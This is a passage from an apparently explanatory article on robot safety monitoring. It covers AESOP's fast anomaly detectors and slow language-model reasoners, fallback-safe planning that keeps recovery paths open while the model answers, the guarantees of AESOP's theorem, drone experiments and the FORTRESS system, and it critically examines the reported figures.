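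The faster model, MPNet, is less accurate than Mistral. MPNet and OWL-ViT together can process almost 19 observations a second, but MPNet missed 31% of the anomalies even with corrected descriptions. Mistral takes 0.32 seconds for each embedding, which limits the detector to about three observations a second. That is still much faster than GPT-4 and slightly faster than the 2023 monitor's sampling rate.

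MPNet had nearly matched Mistral on the written scenes, which contained at most three objects each. In CARLA, its accuracy fell as the number of objects grew, probably because one vector has to represent the whole list of objects, so an odd item changes it less when there are many ordinary ones. Sinha and colleagues conclude that small models suffice for short descriptions but not for a busy street.

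### New roads and failing motors

CLIP needs no object detector and nobody corrected its input, which makes it seem the most practical detector in the table, but its low false positive rate depended on having ordinary images in its record from the same routes where the anomalies later appeared. When the researchers removed those routes from the record, CLIP still caught 99% of the anomalies, but its false positive rate rose from 0.05 to 0.57. An image embedding captures appearance as well as meaning, so unfamiliar buildings can look like an anomaly.

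Text descriptions only partly avoided this problem, even though a new street produces much the same list of objects as an old one. Mistral's false positive rate rose from 0.05 to 0.19 on the withheld routes, even with corrected descriptions. At three observations a second, that means a false alarm about every two seconds, although Sinha and colleagues describe the text-based approach as unaffected by visual novelty.

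A language-based detector can also miss faults that don't appear in a description of the scene. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) tested an AESOP-style detector on a real robotic crane. The faults were motors that ran too slowly and knocks to the crane's load or cable. The researchers wrote out the crane's positions and movements as text, embedded the text with a small language model and measured how far each embedding lay from normal ones. They scored the detector by average precision, which is higher when it catches more faults with fewer false alarms across alarm thresholds. A random signal would score 0.17.

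With accurate motion tracking, the AESOP-style detector scored 0.47, and with cameras alone it scored 0.24. The researchers' own method, which predicts how the crane should move and compares this with what it does, scored 0.93 and 0.77. A simple statistical test on the raw numbers scored 0.40 and 0.22, so the AESOP-style detector gained very little from putting the measurements into words. The comparison did not test AESOP as a whole, since it involved no slow reasoner and the faults were mechanical, but it shows that embedding a sentence about a motor's speed is a poor way to detect that the motor is slightly slow.

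### Quick answers and slow ones since 2024

By 2026, a vision-language model could judge a driving scene in half a second or less if it did not write out its reasoning first. The March 2026 monitor by Runwal and colleagues took about 0.5 seconds on a high-end desktop graphics card, down from about 25 seconds. It used a seven-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that had to answer in one word. The researchers attribute the speedup to a faster way of computing attention (how the model relates parts of its input) and to storing each of the model's weights in four bits. But a version with 16-bit weights took 0.485 seconds in their video test, so the four-bit storage cannot have contributed much.

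Compression could also make the model miss hazards. In one four-bit format, it caught only 7 of 66 hazards on video. Tests on still pictures alone would not have revealed the problem, because there the four-bit version did slightly better than an eight-bit one.

Even the better versions were not ready for use in a car. Runwal and colleagues aimed to catch 90% of hazards, but the 16-bit version caught 77%. They also wanted at least 80% of alarms to be real and report meeting this goal, but their figure of 82.8% comes from still pictures of damaged roads. On video, only 38% of the alarms were real. The full delay is also longer than the half-second, because the monitor judges five-second stretches of video and starts a new one only every two seconds.

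Training can increase speed more than compression can. The vision-language models that Brusnicki and colleagues prompted without further training took 2.6 to 28.7 seconds per image, with GPT-5 the slowest. The small model they trained on labelled driving images took 0.08 seconds and was right 94% of the time. It is nearly as fast as AESOP's fast detector and works directly on real images, so it could plausibly replace that detector wherever labelled anomalies are available for training.

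Reasoning remained slow. In November 2026, Adejumo and colleagues reported results for a monitor that judges the car's action as well as the scene. Its two-step method classified 83.0% of 235 computer-generated clips correctly, compared with 74.5% when the same model judged the video in a single step and 62.1% when it did so without written reasoning. The variant of the two-step method that caught only 19 of 40 ignored hazards took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on an H200, a data-centre chip, although most clips were five seconds long. The chip seems to have been processing six clips at once, so a single clip might take less time, but the researchers do not claim that the monitor could run live.

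When the model had correctly identified what the car should do, it gave the right verdict in 180 of 181 clips. Nearly all the errors came from the earlier step of identifying what the scene required, which benefits from time for reasoning.

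## How does the robot stay safe while the model is thinking?

AESOP's planner keeps escape routes available while a language model decides how to respond to an alarm, because a drone in flight cannot simply pause, and landing on the spot might put it on a busy road.

### The 2023 planner

The group had already built a planner that always keeps a safe fallback path. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a robot repeatedly plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Each time, the planner computes one path for the task and another that ends in a recovery set, a set of states in which the robot can remain safely. For example, a drone that has landed in a field no longer needs its camera to avoid a collision. Both paths begin with the same step, so the robot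 can take that step towards its goal and still reach the recovery set afterwards.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where landing was unsafe, such as a road. It slowed down on the near side until it found an escape path to the far side, then crossed. With a planner that looked for an escape only after the drone's vision had failed, the drone crash-landed on the strip.

The 2023 planner follows its escape path as soon as an alarm sounds, and it cannot return to its task afterwards. This is reasonable when a camera has failed, but it would work poorly with AESOP's fast detector, because the drone would abandon its delivery whenever it saw an unfamiliar object, such as a keyboard.

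### One nominal path and several recovery paths

AESOP plans one nominal path, which pursues the task, and a recovery path to each escape option that it is keeping open. Let x⁰ and u⁰ be the states and control inputs along the nominal path, and xⁱ and uⁱ those along the path to recovery set Rᵢ. Counting steps from the present, the planner minimises a cost C(x⁰, u⁰), such as the distance to the landing pad, subject to these conditions:

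- Every path starts from the robot's current state and obeys its equations of motion, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ).
- Every path respects the known limits on states and inputs, such as walls and maximum thrust.
- Recovery path i is inside Rᵢ by step T + 1, where T is the planning horizon.
- All the paths, including the nominal one, have the same first input.
- The recovery paths have the same inputs as one another for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the language model may take to answer.

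The last condition is AESOP's main addition. For K steps the robot will not know which recovery path it needs, so all the paths must be identical until the model's answer is due, when they may branch.

Sinha and colleagues use this problem in three phases:

1. In ordinary operation, the planner picks recovery sets that it can still reach, solves the problem and carries out the first step of the nominal path. It repeats this until the fast detector raises an alarm.
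2. During the wait, the list of recovery sets stays fixed, and the language model chooses only from that list. After k steps of waiting, the planner requires only K − k shared steps and uses a horizon of T − k. The robot can still make some progress towards its goal, but it usually slows down to keep its options open.
3. When the answer arrives, the robot either follows the path to the chosen recovery set or, if the model has dismissed the anomaly, goes back to ordinary operation.

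In a simulated example, a delivery drone plans in steps of 0.1 seconds, with T = 4 seconds (40 steps) and K = 1.5 seconds (15 steps), and can escape to a grass field or a parking lot. At 2.5 seconds into the flight, the detector flags an unidentified flying object. The two recovery paths are identical until 4.0 seconds, as the drone descends and slows, and then they split. The language model selects the field at 3.8 seconds. The drone must be in that recovery set within T + 1 steps of the alarm, so by 6.6 seconds.

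A robot usually has to slow down to give the model more time to think. *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026) found the same trade-off with a different method, in which a language model for driving uses forecasts meant to cover its own delay. With a one-second forecast, control lagged by about 3 seconds. The lag disappeared once the forecast reached somewhere between two and four seconds, but the car's speed fell from 73 to 50 kilometres per hour as the forecast grew from one second to twelve. There were no collisions at any setting.

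### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 of the AESOP paper guarantees three things if the planner can solve its problem at the start. The robot always stays within its known limits, it can always reach at least one recovery set, and if the language model chooses a recovery set, the robot is inside it by T + 1 steps after the alarm and stays there.

The proof relies on the robot always being able to extend its old plan. Suppose the robot has a path into a field and takes the first step. The rest of the path still leads to the field but is one step shorter. Since the robot can remain in the field once it arrives, adding a step of staying there makes the plan full length again. The same argument applies at every later step of the flight.

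In ordinary operation, this argument guarantees that one recovery path stays available, but not necessarily several. After one step, two old recovery paths share only K − 1 of their remaining steps, while the new plan requires K shared steps. A single path always passes because it has no other path to match. While the robot waits for the model, the required number of shared steps shrinks as time passes, so every option that was open at the alarm stays open.

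The proof contains a small error in its claim that the robot can resume with the same full list of recovery sets after a dismissed alarm. By then the old recovery paths may be about to split, while ordinary operation again requires K shared steps. Here too, the old plans guarantee only one option, but the theorem still holds because it guarantees only one.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

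- The equations of motion are exact. The 2023 planner allowed for bounded wind and bounded errors in the robot's estimate of its position, but AESOP's theorem has no such allowance.
- The recovery sets are truly safe. The mathematics requires only that the robot can stay in them within its known limits, so someone must make sure that the grass field is not full of people.
- The language model answers within K steps.

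Even when all of this holds, the planner cannot help if the fast detector misses an anomaly. To limit missed alarms, the 2023 planner's designers calibrated the monitor on recorded perception failures, so that the chance of missing a failure was at most δ + 1/(n + 1), where δ is a chosen tolerance and n is the number of recorded failures. Keeping this bound below 5% takes at least 20 recorded failures, and the bound holds only if conditions do not change afterwards.

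They tested this on a simulated aircraft taxiing in changing weather, with a vision model trained only on clear mornings. After 100 calibration runs, they made 900 test runs. With the total risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs in which it braked would otherwise have ended in failure. AESOP has no comparable bound, although Sinha and colleagues suggest adding one using the same kind of statistics.

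The theorem also doesn't cover a wrong choice by the language model. If the model classifies a real danger as harmless, the robot continues towards it. The theorem doesn't cover a danger that arrives during the wait either, since the planner accounts for walls and speed limits but not for the strange object that set off the alarm. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) describes a robot supervisor with this limitation. Its language model took a median of 1.5 seconds to answer and checked the robot every two seconds, which was too slow for a pedestrian who could reach the robot in one or two seconds. Its designers switched off its imminent-collision mode and left the robot's MPC to handle pedestrians.

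### Five hundred simulated flights

To measure how much the planner helps, Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment between one and four seconds. The drone could fly at up to 1.5 metres per second along each axis and had four possible landing zones: two grass fields, a rooftop and a parking lot. AESOP solved its planning problem for different combinations of at least two zones and used the solution with the lowest objective value.

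| Planner | Reached the landing zone the model chose |
|---|---|
| Naive: plans a recovery only after the answer | 15% |
| Fallback-safe, 2023: keeps recovery paths but ignores the delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

Correct software was bound to score 100%, because the simulation met the theorem's conditions closely enough. Sinha and colleagues write that AESOP succeeds "by design". Success meant reaching the zone the model had chosen, so landing in a badly chosen zone would have counted. The researchers acknowledge that the correctness of the model's choices needs further analysis.

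The 23% figure is also an unfair measure of the 2023 planner's safety. That planner was designed to escape as soon as an alarm sounds, but in this comparison it kept flying until the language model answered. In one flight, it had paths to the grass fields when the alarm sounded, but switched to paths to the other two zones while it waited. The model then chose a grass field that the drone could no longer reach, and the drone crash-landed. An immediate escape would have avoided this, but it would not have used the model's answer, and it would end the delivery even for a harmless anomaly. The comparison is good evidence that a planner that waits for the model has to allow for the delay.

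### The real drone

The group also flew a real drone, whose task was to land on a red box surrounded by clutter such as a soccer ball and a drill. It could escape by landing on a blue box or by hovering in a holding zone. When the red box was clear, it landed there normally. When another drone was sitting on the red box, it went to the blue one, and when drones were sitting on both, it went to the holding zone. In the keyboard test, the drone slowed down until the language model dismissed the alarm, then sped up.

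The occupied boxes are a good test of semantic anomalies in the original sense, because the drone's record of ordinary flights already included other drones on the ground, and only their position on the landing boxes was unusual. In both flights, the drone began pulling back from the red box before the language model answered.

The simulated allowance of 1.5 seconds was too short for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the real drone's slow reasoner, which took about twice as long on average. To choose a realistic K, the researchers sent the model 500 queries and set K at 4.3 seconds, the time within which 95% of the answers arrived. This makes the bound statistical, because about one answer in twenty should come too late for the theorem to apply. No answer was late in the test flights, but that is weak evidence, because three flights with one query each would have about an 86% chance of no late answers.

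Sinha and colleagues do not specify what the robot should do if time runs out before the model's answer arrives. One remedy could be to choose a default recovery set in advance, such as the holding zone, and send the robot there. The theorem's guarantee of a safe arrival would then no longer depend on the network connection, but the default might be the wrong place to go.

A slower model would also need a longer planning horizon. The real drone planned 10 seconds ahead, which was enough for the longest permitted wait of 4.3 seconds but not for GPT-4's average of 18.9 seconds. The drone flew at no more than 1 metre per second, so it could travel at most 4.3 metres during a 4.3-second wait.

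The drone got its position from a motion-capture system, which uses external cameras that a delivery drone would not have outdoors. The cameras still had a blind spot above the blue box. The planner's equations also left out the extra lift a drone gets close to a surface, and the drone jumped up slightly before landing there. The jump did no harm, but it shows that the assumption of exact motion fails even in a laboratory.

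### FORTRESS

AESOP won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2024 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, according to Sinha and colleagues' project page. However, people still had to mark out its recovery sets by hand, which is practical for two boxes in a laboratory but much less so for a city. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents the group's response, FORTRESS, which finds its own landing places and identifies areas to avoid.

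FORTRESS does its slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. An engineer describes a general strategy in words, such as landing on "empty flat roofs". During ordinary flight, a vision-language model takes about 5.8 seconds to identify places in the camera image that fit the description, and the system stores their coordinates. Another model lists things that could go wrong in the area, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature", which takes between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model.

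The system then uses embeddings to decide which places are dangerous. It compares a description of what is near a place with each failure mode on the list. The distance between them is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and the place counts as dangerous if that distance is below the failure mode's threshold. The system sets each threshold from descriptions of safe scenes. If 95% of the safe scenes were at least 0.30 away from "Worker Injury", for example, a scene at a distance of 0.25 would count as dangerous. In a test with ANYmal, a four-legged robot, a person alone and a ladder alone were acceptable, but a person on a ladder triggered "Worker Injury".

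AESOP's fast detector measures only how unfamiliar a scene is, but FORTRESS measures whether the scene resembles a danger on its list. FORTRESS can therefore tell a harmless novelty from a hazard without waiting for a language model to write out an answer, as long as the hazard is already on the list. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes FORTRESS's rule as accepting a fallback if it is "not close to a known failure state".

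When a separate runtime monitor raises an alarm, FORTRESS takes 0.011 seconds on average for the safety check and 1.28 seconds to plan a path. The planner grows a branching set of paths towards a stored landing place and discards those that pass too close to a danger. If it finds no safe path, it tries another landing place. Unlike AESOP, FORTRESS does not always have a complete escape path ready. Its theorem shows that the robot will safely follow a path once the planner has found one with enough clearance, but not that such a path exists.

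Ganai and colleagues compared the safety check with asking a language model directly whether a scene was safe. The boat and car scenes were written descriptions, and the ANYmal scenes came from the real robot in a room under construction. The figures are balanced accuracies.

| Method | Boat | Car | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
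| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

FORTRESS has the best score in every column, but with a different embedding model each time. Voyage AI's model was excellent on the boat scenes but caught only 59% of the dangers on the real robot. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini never scored below 0.83, whereas every version of FORTRESS scored 0.73 or lower in at least one column. An engineer would need labelled examples of dangerous scenes from the robot's surroundings to choose the embedding model, and the method is supposed to work without them.

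The advantage in speed is much clearer. GPT-4o took 0.49 seconds to judge a scene, o4-mini took 2.68 and o3-mini took 3.23. A planner has to judge many places along a path. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well judge more accurately, but the argument for preparing the slow reasoning in advance doesn't depend on how accurate they are.

In tests on written drone scenes, FORTRESS's performance generally rose and then levelled off as its list of failure modes grew from one to 50. A longer list could make the system too cautious, since each added failure mode is another chance to flag a safe place. One model's list of 50 for a city drone included "Parked Vehicle" and "Tall Building Nearby". FORTRESS probably avoids excess caution because it sets each threshold using scenes known to be safe.

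In the CARLA simulator, a drone had to land on a city's rooftops, some of which held people, fire trucks or traffic cones. FORTRESS found and followed safe plans more than 90% of the time. A version of AESOP planned paths close to a fire truck and a rooftop party. But this version used FORTRESS's landing places and path planner, and only kept a fixed distance from physical objects, so the comparison shows the value of recognising dangerous areas but does not test AESOP's tree of recovery paths. Another method, which stayed at least four metres from every detected object, often found no path.

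FORTRESS ran on a real drone, again with motion capture, and chose where to land among model buildings. One was on fire, one had a ladder and caution tape on its roof, and one had a rooftop car park with two vehicles. The drone landed on a roof garden.

In their abstract, Ganai and colleagues promise to "eliminate the need for hard-coded fallbacks", but they acknowledge that they still write the general strategies themselves. The landing places also have to stay still, so the system cannot yet plan to merge into a lane of moving traffic. It keeps a fixed distance from each danger, whatever the wind or the surface. It is designed to prevent failures, not to limit the damage once a robot is failing.
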